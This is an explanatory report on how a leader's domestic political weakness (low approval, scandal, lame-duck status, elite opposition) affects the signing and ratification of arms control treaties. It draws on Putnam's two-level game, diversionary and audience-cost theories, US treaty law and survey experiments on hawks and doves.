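# Does domestic political weakness make leaders more or less willing to sign arms control agreements?

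## What counts as weakness, and what it takes to conclude an agreement

Arms control agreements are written commitments between potential enemies to limit their weapons, their forces or how they use them. Leaders who negotiate them also have to survive politics at home, and the American record seems to support two opposite views of how domestic trouble affects the result. In November 1986 the US attorney general disclosed that Ronald Reagan's administration had secretly sold arms to Iran and used the profits to help rebels in Nicaragua. Reagan's approval fell from 63% to 47%, according to Gallup's *Reaction to Iran-Contra 30 Years Ago* (2016). A year later Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the first agreement to eliminate an entire class of US and Soviet nuclear missiles, according to the Reagan Library (1988). Jimmy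 Carter, who had struggled with Congress for much of his term, signed the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II) in June 1979, but it never entered into force, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)*.

A president in political trouble can sign an arms control agreement. It is harder to say whether the trouble influenced the signing, and the answer depends a good deal on how one defines "weak" and "agreement".

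### What arms control covers

The usual definition of arms control comes from the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who in 1961 described it as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, limit its violence if it comes, and reduce the political and economic costs of preparing for it. The political scientist Jane Vaynman adopts this definition in *Enemies in Agreement* and includes in it limits on the number or type of weapons, on where troops and weapons may be stationed, and on how states may use them, as well as measures against accidental war. The definition doesn't require states to disarm. SALT II, for example, would have made the Soviet Union give up about 270 missiles and bombers, while the United States was already under the treaty's ceiling and could have built more.

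The breadth matters because agreements differ greatly in how much domestic opposition a leader must overcome to conclude them. A leader too weak to scrap missiles that the armed forces want to keep may easily agree to a hotline between capitals, which meets almost no opposition.

In the late 1950s, with memories of McCarthyism still fresh, an American who asserted a common interest with Moscow could look soft on communism, Jervis recalls in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*. That suspicion never quite went away, and it is one reason a leader's standing at home matters for arms control.

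### Five kinds of weakness

In this report, domestic political weakness means a leader's reduced hold on office or on policy. It takes at least five forms, which may not all affect a leader's willingness to sign an agreement in the same way.

Low approval mainly makes people less willing to trust a leader's judgment. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam compares personal popularity to an all-purpose glue for a leader's coalition. He cites car workers who disliked a profit-sharing plan but would accept it because their union president wanted it. An unpopular leader has to persuade such people on the merits of the agreement. But such a leader also has more to gain from a success that voters notice.

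Scandal is different from unpopularity, though people often treat them as the same thing. In December 1986, Reagan's job rating was down 16 points, but 75% of Americans still approved of him as a person. According to the History News Network, second-term presidents in the half-century before George W. Bush's second term, except Nixon, mostly stayed popular while their scandals unfolded. Scandal does bring investigation and, in the worst case, the threat of removal. A foreign government then has to ask whether the leader will still be in office when it is time to carry out the agreement.

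A leader who loses the legislature may stay just as popular but lose votes and control of the timetable. For US treaties, this does less damage than one might expect. With all 100 senators voting, a treaty needs 67 votes, so a president whose party holds 55 seats already needs 12 from the opposition. If the party drops to 45 seats, the president needs 22, which is harder but not a new kind of problem. Where the opposition favors arms control more than the president's own party does, those 22 votes may be easier to win than the last few in the president's party.

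Lame-duck leaders, those at the end of a term, are perhaps the oddest case. Putnam presumes that leaders normally put domestic politics first, partly because their jobs depend on it. A leader who cannot run again has less reason to do so and can sign an unpopular agreement with little personal risk. But the other side must then guess what the successor will do. American presidents have withdrawn from their predecessors' treaties: the United States left the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019 (Congressional Research Service, *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*, 2026).

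In an autocracy, the kind of weakness that matters most is opposition within the ruling elite. Generals or party rivals can block a deal even though no parliament has to vote on it. In 1930, Japan's constitutional arrangements gave the military a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty. Outsiders often cannot see this kind of weakness, and Putnam points out that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship have trouble convincing anyone that domestic pressure limits what they can agree to.

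Leaders are rarely weak in only one way. By the end of 1986, Reagan faced a scandal, a falling approval rating and a constitutional bar on another term, and his party had been defeated in the midterms. We cannot tell from his case alone which of these mattered.

### Wanting, signing, ratifying, complying

To conclude an agreement, a leader has to want it, sign it, obtain ratification (formal approval at home) and then see that the country complies. Much confusion comes from treating evidence about one of these four steps as evidence about another.

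Ratification does not always determine whether countries carry out a treaty. After SALT II failed to enter into force, Washington and Moscow both pledged to keep to its terms. Reagan ended the US commitment in May 1986, when he announced that the treaty would no longer guide his decisions on nuclear forces. Even without such pledges, international law obliges a state that has signed a treaty not to defeat its purpose before ratification, as Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* notes of SALT II. Both countries had ratified New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, but in 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped exchanging data while promising to observe the limits.

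A failed ratification does not always show that a leader was politically weak. The Treaty of Versailles, which Vaynman counts as an arms control agreement because it disarmed Germany, is an example. Putnam cites evidence that perhaps 80% of the American public and of the Senate would have accepted the treaty with certain reservations, and that Britain and France could have tolerated them. On this account, Woodrow Wilson had the votes, and the treaty failed because he refused the reservations.

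Domestic weakness can therefore make a leader more willing to conclude a treaty but less able to do so. As popularity falls, a leader who hopes a treaty will restore some of it wants the treaty more but has less goodwill to help get it approved. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, where a government breaks a promise because doing so benefits it, from involuntary defection, where it cannot keep the promise because it fails to win approval at home. Weakness at home mainly raises the risk of involuntary defection, and foreign governments know it. Between 1985 and 1987 the Germans worried that Reagan would be politically unable to carry out any promise to cut the US budget deficit, however sincere. A partner with such doubts will ask for more in return or wait for a stronger leader.

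### The two-level game

Putnam calls the leader's predicament a two-level game. The leader bargains with the foreign government at one table and with domestic legislators, agencies, interest groups and advisers at the other. A deal has to be acceptable at both tables. The win-set is the set of all deals that would win approval at home, and two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

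Suppose countries A and B are negotiating how many missiles B will scrap in return for a fixed cut by A. B's leaders will scrap at most 200. Each of the 100 members of A's legislature has a minimum number they would accept. A deal at 120 would satisfy a bare majority, but satisfying two thirds takes 170. Now suppose A's president loses standing. Some members who had trusted the president's assurances want more proof that the deal is a good one, and the number needed to satisfy two thirds rises to 210, which is more than B will accept.

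| Situation in A | A can ratify | B can accept | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority required | 120 or more | up to 200 | 120 to 200 |
| Two thirds required | 170 or more | up to 200 | 170 to 200 |
| Two thirds required, weak president | 210 or more | up to 200 | none |
| The same, after a side payment | 190 or more | up to 200 | 190 to 200 |

A side payment is a concession to sceptics at home, such as extra weapons spending, in exchange for their votes. Here it brings the threshold back down to 190, which allows the deal to go through. Carter used public works projects this way to win over wavering senators on the Panama Canal Treaty.

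In the second row, the stricter rule narrows the range of possible deals, but every deal that remains is a good one for A. Putnam, following Schelling, concludes that a tight constraint at home is a bargaining advantage, because the negotiator can truthfully say that nothing less would pass. A little weakness may therefore improve a leader's terms, while a little more would prevent an agreement. During the 1954 talks on Trieste, the Italian government warned that it could lose the election unless it got something, and the British negotiator recalled that this argument nearly always worked. In 1977 American officials reasoned that delay endangered Panama's ruler, Omar Torrijos, and that Panama would be impossible to deal with without him. In both cases the other side made concessions to a weak leader because it feared who might come next.

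The table also assumes that everybody knows the numbers. If A's negotiators still believe that 170 is enough, they may sign a treaty at 185 that the legislature then rejects. If everybody knew the numbers, nobody would submit a deal that was bound to fail, so when a treaty is signed and then stalls, either someone misjudged or something changed between signature and vote. At least the second happened with SALT II. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and on 3 January 1980 the White House (1980) announced that Carter had asked the Senate to delay its debate.

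Arms control gives leaders less chance to exploit divisions among their opponents at home than many economic questions do. On those questions, some opponents think a deal goes too far and others think it doesn't go far enough, so a skilful leader can play them against each other or find allies in the other country. Putnam argues that the SALT talks were different because few people at home complain that a treaty takes away too many of the enemy's weapons. The criticism comes mostly from hawks, who favour confrontation, and a stronger hawkish camp shrinks the win-set. The difference is smaller when a treaty trades one type of weapon for another, such as missiles at sea for bombers, because the armed services then have different things to lose.

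Putnam called the two-level game a metaphor that still needed a formal theory. His simplest version assumes that leaders have no policy aims of their own, an assumption he later drops. *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne 2011) uses archival research on the Vietnam peace talks to challenge the theory. The theory works best as a way to ask who must approve a deal and what they would accept. It does not predict how much a given loss of popularity will change those answers.

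### Treaties and executive agreements

In the United States, the size of the win-set depends heavily on the legal form of the commitment. The Constitution lets the president make treaties "provided two thirds of the Senators present concur". In a full Senate, 34 opponents can therefore stop a treaty, an arrangement Carter described in his memoirs as "an unhappy and unique feature of our democracy". The draft that the Constitutional Convention first considered gave the treaty power to the Senate alone, but several delegates objected, according to the U.S. Senate's *Advice and Consent*. Senators vote on a resolution of ratification, which empowers the president to ratify the treaty but does not itself ratify it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains. The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5, according to Voteview's *100th Congress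 > Senate > Vote 586*.

Senators can also attach conditions. When they approved New START in 2010, they called for talks on Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. The Obama, Trump and Biden administrations all tried and failed to negotiate limits on those weapons.

An executive agreement is an international commitment that a president makes without submitting it to the Senate, as the National Archives' *Locating Information on Historical Treaties in U.S. Senate Records* explains. Congress has restricted the use of executive agreements to limit arms, which makes them less useful to a president who cannot find 67 Senate votes for a treaty. Under a provision dating from 1961, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, no action under any Act may oblige the country to reduce or limit its forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" except by treaty or by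 further legislation. Congress added the words about military significance in 1994; the earlier text covered any obligation to disarm, reduce or limit. Legislation must pass both houses but does not need two thirds of either, so it suits a president who has a working majority in Congress but not two thirds of the Senate. For a president who has lost the House, it may be no easier than a treaty.

A president acting alone is limited to lighter forms of arms control: hotlines, exchanges of information, and perhaps political pledges that create no legal obligation. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep observing New START's limits after the treaty ran out if the United States did the same. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American reply. An informal arrangement of that sort would not have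 needed the votes of 67 senators, but the United States did not want one, at least on those terms.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which is fewer than one a year worldwide and only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. Weak leaders, by contrast, are common. Reagan's approval stayed below 50% for most of 1987, and every president who wins a second term ends it as a lame duck. If leaders were weak half the time and weakness had no effect, weak leaders would still sign about half of all agreements, and there would be dozens of examples to cite.

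Lists of treaties and Senate votes are also incomplete evidence, because leaders too weak to get a treaty through may never start negotiating. Putnam notes that the expectation of rejection at home can end talks before any formal vote. The treaties that reach the Senate are disproportionately ones that somebody thought would pass. Weakness may also be a result of negotiating rather than a cause, since a leader can lose supporters by courting an adversary.

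The most serious problem is that weakness and agreement may share a cause, most likely economic strain. Economic strain makes a leader unpopular and an arms race harder to afford. In Putnam's terms, it raises the cost of no agreement, which enlarges the win-set just as the leader's approval drops. Vaynman makes a related point that foreign observers may take public unrest as a sign that a government faces a new choice between welfare and weapons. A comparison of approval ratings with signatures would then show unpopular leaders signing more, even if unpopularity itself had no effect or made signing less likely.

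Changes on the other side can also make a leader's weakness look like the cause of an agreement. Jervis attributes the arms control breakthroughs of the Gorbachev years more to change inside the Soviet Union than to technology or the balance of power. If that is right, Reagan's bad year may have had little to do with his treaty.

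## What theories predict about weak leaders

If Reagan's troubles contributed to his treaty, they could have done so in several ways. Theories of how leaders behave help distinguish among these because they propose different motives, which leave different evidence. A president who signs to look like a statesman again needs a signing ceremony soon but can accept a treaty that later stalls, while one who signs to constrain a successor gains nothing from a stalled treaty.

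Most of these theories began as explanations of war, developed by political scientists who wanted to know whether leaders in trouble start conflicts. Applying them to arms control takes some care, because avoiding a war is not the same as agreeing to limit weapons.

### Diversion

In the summer of 1998, Bill Clinton admitted on television to a relationship with a White House intern. Three days later, the administration announced air strikes on suspected terrorist sites in Sudan and Afghanistan. Bombers had just attacked two US embassies in East Africa, which gave Clinton an obvious reason to act, but many observers suspected he also had a political motive. According to FPRI (2017), an American think tank, a journalist asked the defence secretary, William Cohen, about *Wag the Dog*, a film in which the White House invents a war to distract the public from a president's sex scandal.

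Diversionary theory holds that leaders use foreign policy to draw attention away from trouble at home. Chiozza and Goemans, in *Peace through Insecurity*, describe two psychological versions of it. In one, the leader blames a foreign enemy for his own failed policies. In the other, a foreign threat strengthens people's sense of national identity, so they set aside their complaints and rally around the flag. Both versions require an enemy that looks dangerous. A leader who signs a missile treaty with that enemy gives up the scapegoat and much of the threat, so this form of the theory predicts that domestic weakness makes leaders want arms control less.

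Chiozza and Goemans tested diversionary theory on 1,364 leaders who held office between 1919 and 1992. They estimated the risk that a leader would lose office together with the risk that the leader would start an international crisis, because each can affect the other. Contrary to the theory, leaders with a low risk of losing office were about three times as likely to start a crisis as leaders with a high risk, possibly because only secure leaders can survive a defeat. Chiozza and Goemans also found no rally effect, as leaders were more likely to lose office when a crisis was more likely.

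This is good evidence that insecure leaders start fewer crises, but it doesn't show that they prefer peace. The average leader had only about a 1% chance of starting a crisis in any given year, and the data cover each leader but not the opponent. A leader who sought a crisis but found no rival willing to engage would appear peaceful in the data. Other statistical tests of diversion contradict one another, as Fravel (2010) points out in *The Limits of Diversion*.

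Rivals may well avoid confronting a leader who could use a conflict to distract from trouble at home. If Moscow can see that an American president would benefit from a confrontation, it has a reason not to provoke one until the president's troubles pass. *Strategic conflict avoidance and the diversionary use of force (2005)* tested this idea on rivals of the United States, using data on how governments acted towards one another, and found qualified support. The rivals behaved more cooperatively when the American economy was doing badly.

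On this view, a weak leader may get a friendlier partner without wanting one. A rival can easily tone down its speeches or postpone a military exercise. Giving up weapons is much riskier while the other side has a motive to fight, and a rival that takes that motive seriously should be reluctant to do it. Very strong rivals also have less need to avoid conflict. Avoidance therefore predicts calmer relations, which may help negotiations start, more clearly than it predicts a signed agreement.

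A leader can also draw attention away from problems at home by making peace. On 26 October 1972 Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, announced that peace was "at hand" in Vietnam, and two weeks later Nixon won 61% of the popular vote. The Conversation's *Why meeting with Putin may just give Trump a popularity boost* opens with this example and considers whether peace helps presidents more than war. Nixon won by so much that it's hard to give one press conference much credit.

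American presidents have attended more than 2,000 summits since the Second World War, and a University of Missouri dissertation, *The political and economic consequences of the summit diplomatic activity*, argues that a summit can raise a president's approval slightly and briefly. The effect may be small partly because summits are common. Malis and Smith (2020) report that recent US presidents have spent a third of their days in office visiting or hosting foreign heads of state. A first meeting with a long-standing enemy is presumably bigger news than a routine meeting with an ally.

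A summit may help a leader whom people consider incompetent because it shows the leader handling something difficult. The scapegoat and rally theories don't explain this benefit. A study summarised in Peace Science Digest found that leaders facing riots, strikes and demonstrations tended to avoid conflict with their traditional adversaries. The fights they did pick were more often with powerful states, which the study attributes to a wish to demonstrate competence. An agreement with a powerful adversary would also demonstrate competence, at less risk. If diversion works this way, weak leaders should seek summits and signings but have less reason to care about ratification, which comes months later and gets less news coverage.

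### Gambling for resurrection

A leader who expects to lose office soon can't be punished much further for failure, but success might bring years more in power. This gives the leader reason to take risks that a secure leader would refuse. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, analysed it as a problem of control, in which voters want the head of government to act on their behalf abroad but know much less about the situation than the leader does.

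Suppose a leader needs at least 50% support to stay in office, and an arms control agreement will move support up or down by 15 points with equal chance. A leader at 40% will lose office without an agreement. Signing one moves support to 55% or 25%, so the chance of survival rises from zero to one half. A leader at 60% is safe without an agreement. Signing one moves support to 75% or 45%, so the chance of survival falls from one to one half. If both leaders care only about staying in office, the weak one will sign and the strong one won't.

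Suppose the agreement must first pass at home. It passes with probability 0.4 if the leader is weak and 0.9 if the leader is strong, and a leader who loses the vote is certain to lose 15 points. The leader at 40% now survives with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by signing and zero by refusing, so this leader still signs. The leader at 60% survives with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 by signing and is certain to survive by refusing, so this leader still refuses. The table adds two leaders who are further from the 50% line.

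| Support before any agreement | Chance of survival without signing | With an agreement that needs no approval | With an agreement that must pass at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 60% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a hundred leaders each have 40% support, all of them sign. Forty get the agreement through, 60 fail, and 20 keep their jobs. Signing lowers their support by 9 points on average, because failed votes reduce it and the gains and losses after successful votes cancel out. They sign anyway because they would lose office at 40% just as surely as at 31%.

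In the example, the relation between weakness and signing also isn't linear. Only leaders between 35% and 50% have a reason to gamble, and only those between 50% and 65% have a reason to hold back. Leaders below 35% can't reach safety even if the agreement is a great success. Leaders at 65% or above survive even if it fails badly, so they can sign whatever they think is right, and nine times in ten they will get it approved. A researcher who compared the average "weak" leader with the average "strong" one could therefore get very different results depending on how many leaders from each range were in the sample.

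This prediction depends heavily on the assumed 15-point swing in support. If an agreement moves support by only 3 points either way, which is closer to what the summit evidence suggests, then only leaders between 47% and 50% gain anything by gambling. A leader with less support than that needs a dramatic agreement, such as one that abolishes a class of weapon, because a hotline won't move enough votes. But dramatic agreements are also the hardest for a weak leader to get approved. And if the boost fades within weeks, it is useful only just before an election or a vote of confidence.

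The same arithmetic applies to war. In Chiozza and Goemans's data, leaders who won or drew a conflict reduced their risk of losing office by 44 to 50% compared with leaders who stayed at peace, while leaders who lost a conflict were no worse off. Fighting looks like a good gamble on those figures, yet insecure leaders entered conflicts less often than secure ones. Perhaps the leaders who fought had picked fights they expected to win, in which case an insecure leader couldn't count on the same odds. The finding still counts against the idea that leaders in danger readily gamble on foreign policy, though less so for treaties than for wars, because a failed treaty doesn't kill people.

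### Legacy and lock-in

A lame duck is in much the same position as the leader at 30% in the table, because the agreement's effect on public opinion won't change how long either stays in office. The usual prediction is that lame ducks, with no more elections to win, seek a legacy by impressing historians, who are thought to admire peacemakers.

The formal model in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* implies that leaders concede more readily in international bargaining when the outcome has less effect on their tenure and when losing office is less painful. An American president can expect a comfortable life after leaving office, while a dictator who falls may face prison or worse and so has strong reason to avoid concessions that could weaken the regime. The model therefore predicts that a term-limited president will concede more readily than a threatened autocrat, though people might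 call both weak.

Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi (2015) also consider leaders who are free from reelection pressure, but they reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, fear of losing office makes democratic leaders less tempted to go to war. Leaders who can't run again don't have that fear, so democracies with term limits should be more prone to conflict during a leader's last term.

Both arguments can be right. Leaders who don't have to face the voters can do what they personally prefer, and some prefer treaties while others prefer to settle scores. The end of a term by itself should therefore make leaders' choices more varied. It should lead to more arms control only if leaders believe they will be remembered better for peace than for victory, and nothing in the electoral argument supports that assumption.

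Lame ducks also have less to offer senators in return for their votes. A senator who supports a president's treaty may want help in the next campaign, a favour in next year's budget or a post for an ally, and a president with ten months left can promise little of this. So being close to leaving office frees a president to sign an unpopular treaty but also makes the treaty harder to ratify. Lame ducks who remain popular with the public lose less of this bargaining power.

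A leader who expects to be replaced may have a different reason to sign, which is to bind the successor. The value of this lock-in depends on how likely the replacement is. Let *p* be the chance of losing office and *V* the value that the leader places on keeping a certain limit on weapons. Suppose a successor would keep the limit with probability *a* if there were no treaty, and with the higher probability *b* if there were one. A leader who stays in office will keep the limit in any case, so the treaty adds

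*p* × (*b* − *a*) × *V*.

If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.7, a leader with an 80% chance of losing office gains 0.32*V* from the treaty, and a leader with a 20% chance gains 0.08*V*. This leader would sign even if the treaty were sure to be unpopular, whereas a gambler signs to win over voters. The motive is also stronger when the likely successor is a hawk, because *a* is then small.

The theory depends on *b* − *a*, the treaty's effect on a successor who dislikes it. American presidents have withdrawn from both the ABM and the INF Treaty, so this effect is clearly limited. Its size also depends on the treaty's terms. A successor can lift a cap on missile numbers with an announcement, but needs money and factories to replace missiles that a predecessor has scrapped. Leaders who want to bind a successor should therefore prefer agreements that destroy weapons and begin doing so early.

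A leader's attempt to lock in arms control can fail, because legislators who support the likely successor can recognize the treaty's purpose and, if they have the votes, delay it until after the election. Leaders can also lock in policies other than arms control. A hawk who expects to lose to a dove might sign contracts for new bombers, or conclude a narrow treaty now in the hope of preventing a broader one later.

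The foreign partner makes a similar calculation. If the partner expects a tougher successor, it should settle quickly with the current leader, as the Americans did with Torrijos. If it expects a more flexible one, it should wait, and the departing leader will get no agreement.

### Regime insecurity

Rulers who face a rebellion, a separatist province or a plot in the army have more to fear than losing an election, and they may need calm abroad to concentrate on the danger at home. Soldiers who guard a border can't also police the capital, and a hostile neighbour may be sheltering or arming the rebels. The regime-insecurity argument holds that such rulers will compromise with foreign rivals, whereas diversionary theory predicts the opposite from the same domestic trouble. Fravel has applied the regime-insecurity argument to China's territorial disputes.

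The argument is somewhat more plausible because the alternatives are difficult. In *Diversionary War*, Oakes (2012) compares two responses to unrest, provoking a conflict abroad and appeasing the opposition with political and economic concessions, and finds that diversion is at best ineffectual. Concessions cost money, though, so a ruler who needs money for wages or food subsidies has a reason to stop an arms race. The study described in Peace Science Digest also fits the argument, since regime insecurity would lead a ruler to leave traditional adversaries alone during mass protests.

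How far this argument applies to arms control depends on what resources an agreement would free. Troop reductions and demilitarised border zones release soldiers whom the ruler can use elsewhere. Limits on long-range nuclear missiles release very few soldiers and save money mostly in later years, when the ruler may be gone or the unrest over. The argument therefore predicts agreements on conventional forces better than it predicts nuclear ones. A state whose economy can't sustain its weapons programmes is a partial exception, because the future cost of those programmes is part of its domestic problem.

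Rulers under threat also depend on their armed forces to stay in power, so cutting the military budget is risky, because a coup would remove them faster than a bad economy would. Some will prefer to reduce tensions without a formal agreement, by pulling troops back or dropping a demand, which brings most of the benefits and leaves the generals their weapons. Rulers who do sign have that reason to comply only while the danger at home lasts, and may want the weapons back once they have crushed the rebellion.

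These explanations all concern the weak leader's own motives, while Vaynman's theory focuses largely on the rival, which becomes less certain what the troubled state will do next.

### Whether a weak leader's promise is credible

Partners also want to know whether a promise will hold. An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers at home for breaking a public commitment. The theory comes from the study of crises. Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader decides, at every moment, whether to attack, back down or escalate. The audience cost of backing down rises the longer the public confrontation lasts, so a leader who is bluffing tends to give up early, and one who stays in shows real resolve. The side whose domestic audience can punish it more severely is less likely to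 back down.

If promises to limit weapons worked like threats in a crisis, political weakness would have an ambiguous effect on their credibility. Suppose that breaking an agreement lowers a leader's support by 5 points, and that a leader again needs 50% to survive. A leader at 52% would lose office by breaking the agreement, so the promise is credible. A leader at 70% would survive the drop, and a leader at 35% would lose office either way, so audience costs do little to make their promises credible. On these numbers, the most reliable partner is a leader who is somewhat vulnerable but can still stay in office by keeping the agreement.

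However, breaking a treaty differs from backing down in a crisis in ways that mostly weaken the mechanism. A crisis usually ends within weeks, under the leader who made the threat, but a treaty may run for decades and be abandoned by a successor who never made the promise. The successor may even have campaigned against the treaty and gain support by leaving it. For a weak leader, who is likely to be replaced soon, the risk of a successor leaving the treaty matters more than any personal reputation for consistency.

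Treaty violations are also harder to see than retreats in a crisis. Everyone can see a fleet turn back, but a few extra warheads in a bunker may stay secret for years, and even if inspectors find them, the two governments may disagree about whether the treaty allows them. Many treaties also permit withdrawal after a period of notice, so a leader can end the commitment without breaking it. In Fearon's model, the penalty for backing down grows as the confrontation continues, whereas the public may forget a treaty it approved ten years ago.

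Voters also seem to punish leaders less for breaking a promise of restraint than for abandoning a threat. *Backing out or Backing In?* reports a survey experiment in which people in the United States and other countries judged hypothetical presidents who reversed themselves. Presidents lost support when they abandoned a threat to act. They also lost support, but less, when they promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it. Breaking an arms limit is closer to the second case because the leader has promised restraint. Public disapproval should therefore give a treaty partner some protection against violations, but less than Fearon's crisis model would suggest. Critics of audience-cost theory add that people care more about whether a policy is good than about whether the leader has been consistent. If so, public disapproval would give almost no protection to an unpopular treaty.

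Audience costs can also affect a leader's choices before signing. A leader who publicly promises a treaty early in a negotiation faces political damage at home for returning without one. A weak leader is least able to withstand that damage and may accept a bad agreement to avoid it. For the same reason, a weak leader who has promised never to give way may reject a good agreement.

### Why voters trust a hawk who compromises

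In some of the best-known cases of peacemaking, the leader had built a career on opposing compromise. Cukierman and Tommasi (1995), in *When Does it Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, cite Nixon, a strong anti-communist who opened relations with communist China, and the Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin, who opposed trading land for peace for ten years before giving up the whole Sinai for peace with Egypt. They try to identify the conditions under which such unlikely leaders have the advantage in carrying out big changes. Leaders also carry out big changes they already favour, as Margaret Thatcher did with privatisation.

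In their model, everyone's preferred policy depends on a settled leaning and on outside circumstances, such as how likely the adversary is to keep a bargain. The party in power can observe these circumstances, but voters can't. Voters also can't observe the party's internal politics, which shift its position. The party commits to a policy, and then voters decide whether to re-elect it. If they choose the challenger, the challenger learns the circumstances and adopts whatever policy it then prefers. Voters use the party's policy as evidence about the circumstances, but they can't be sure how much of it reflects internal politics.

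A simplified version, which ignores that parties also adjust their proposals to win votes, shows the effect. Policies fall on a scale from 0, the most dovish, to 100, the most hawkish. The dovish party normally favours 30, the median voter 50 and the hawkish party 70. Each party in turn holds office and proposes the same treaty, at 30.

When the dove proposes the treaty, voters learn nothing, because the dove always wanted that policy. The median voter stays at 50, 20 points from both the treaty at 30 and the hawkish challenger's policy at 70, so the election is a toss-up. When the hawk proposes it, voters see a leader 40 points from the usual position and look for a reason. If they attribute half the move to circumstances, the median voter moves 20 points, to 30, where the treaty is. The dovish challenger would now want a policy at 10, 20 points from the median voter, so the hawk wins comfortably.

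The advantage exists only if the incumbent knows more than the public, the change is large and rare, it needs the approval of a majority, and its results come after the vote. A major arms control treaty meets most of these conditions, at least in a democracy. In the published version, Cukierman and Tommasi show that under some conditions a party's electoral prospects improve the more untypical its proposal is.

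Domestic weakness can partly undermine this. Voters who see a hawk propose a treaty in the middle of a scandal can also explain it as an attempt to change the subject. If they therefore attribute only a quarter of the 40-point move to circumstances, the median voter moves to 40, which is 10 points from the treaty and 20 points from the dovish challenger's policy at 20. The hawk still wins, but by a smaller margin. A scandal should therefore reduce a hawk's credibility without destroying it, provided that voters think the leader had to overcome convictions to propose the treaty.

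Cowen and Sutter (1998), in *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, distinguish policy questions that depend on information from those that depend on values. Whether Moscow will cheat on a treaty is largely a question of information, and a hawk's endorsement can change minds about it. But an endorsement is unlikely to persuade voters who think it is wrong to sign anything with a hostile dictatorship. A weak hawk who relies on such voters can lose their support by signing, without gaining support elsewhere.

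The political scientist Kenneth Schultz argues in *The Politics of Risking Peace* (2005) that hawks have another advantage, which doesn't depend on information. As Goldfien explains in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, a leader from a hawkish party who pursues diplomacy moves towards the political centre, where the median voter is. A dove who does the same looks more dovish, and may have to take tough positions elsewhere to avoid seeming soft. Goldfien also notes that doves may pursue diplomacy with rivals when comfortably ahead in the polls, because they expect punishment for cooperating too much. Weakness should therefore discourage doves more than hawks.

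Hawks have more credibility at home, but they are less inclined to negotiate in the first place. Foreign governments may also find a dove's eagerness attractive, particularly, Goldfien argues, in a leader who doesn't answer to voters. A hawk's advantage is therefore mostly in getting an agreement approved. Why a hawk would want one has to be explained by the other theories or by a change in the adversary.

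The hardest practical problem is deciding who counts as a hawk. Cukierman and Tommasi count Anwar Sadat, Begin's Egyptian partner, as a hawk because he had led a fairly effective war against Israel, but Goldfien counts him as a dove. Nixon's trip to China is no evidence about what a weakened hawk can do, because he went in February 1972, before the Watergate burglary.

The table lists what each theory predicts when a leader becomes weaker. A plus means the step becomes more likely, and a minus means it becomes less likely.

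| Theory | Predicted effect of weakness | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion by confrontation | − | Wanting |
| Diversion by summit | + | Signing |
| Avoidance by adversaries | Slight +, through the other side | Signing |
| Gambling for resurrection | + just below the survival line, − just above it | Wanting and signing |
| Gambling, once approval is needed | − | Ratifying |
| Legacy-seeking | + for leaders who already favour an agreement | Wanting and signing |
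| A lame duck's loss of bargaining power | − | Ratifying |
| Lock-in | +, if the successor is likely to be more hawkish | Wanting and signing |
| Regime insecurity | +, mainly for conventional forces | Wanting, and complying while the threat lasts |
| Audience costs | + for a vulnerable leader, − for one sure to lose | Complying |
| "Nixon to China" | Small − for hawks, larger − for doves | Signing and ratifying |

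## What survey experiments show about how voters judge cooperation

Some of these predictions are about voters, for example that they will trust a hawk's treaty more than a dove's. The historical record is a poor test of them because leaders rarely propose treaties they expect the public to reject.

Survey experiments avoid this problem by asking about an imaginary leader. Researchers write a short story about a president and randomly assign respondents to versions that differ in only one detail, so that half read, say, that he is a hawk and half that he is a dove. A large gap in approval between the groups therefore almost certainly comes from that detail.

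Survey experiments isolate how voters react to a leader's choice, but they don't show what the leader would choose. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, use approval ratings as a stand-in for what presidents want, reasoning that politicians want to win elections and approval helps them do so. That is sensible for a first-term president, but much less so for a lame duck or for an autocrat who worries more about his generals than about the public.

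### Peaceful gestures by hawks and doves

*Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019) used a series of survey experiments to test the idea that only a Nixon could go to China, for which the existing evidence was mixed. In one of them, which Mattes and Weeks (2018) also described for general readers, 1,200 Americans in spring 2017 read about a fictional President Richards, in office in 2027 when relations with China were very tense. Richards was described as a hawk or a dove, and as a Democrat or a Republican. In half the versions he withdrew troops and cancelled military exercises in the Arctic, and in the other half he changed nothing.

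Compared with leaving things alone, the gesture raised disapproval by 35 points for a dove and 12 points for a hawk, so the hawk had a 23-point advantage. With about 300 people in each of the four groups, that figure could be off by roughly 11 points either way through chance, so the hawk clearly had an advantage but its size is uncertain. The results fit two explanations that theorists had already proposed. Respondents were more confident that the gesture served the national interest when a hawk made it, and they tended to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate.

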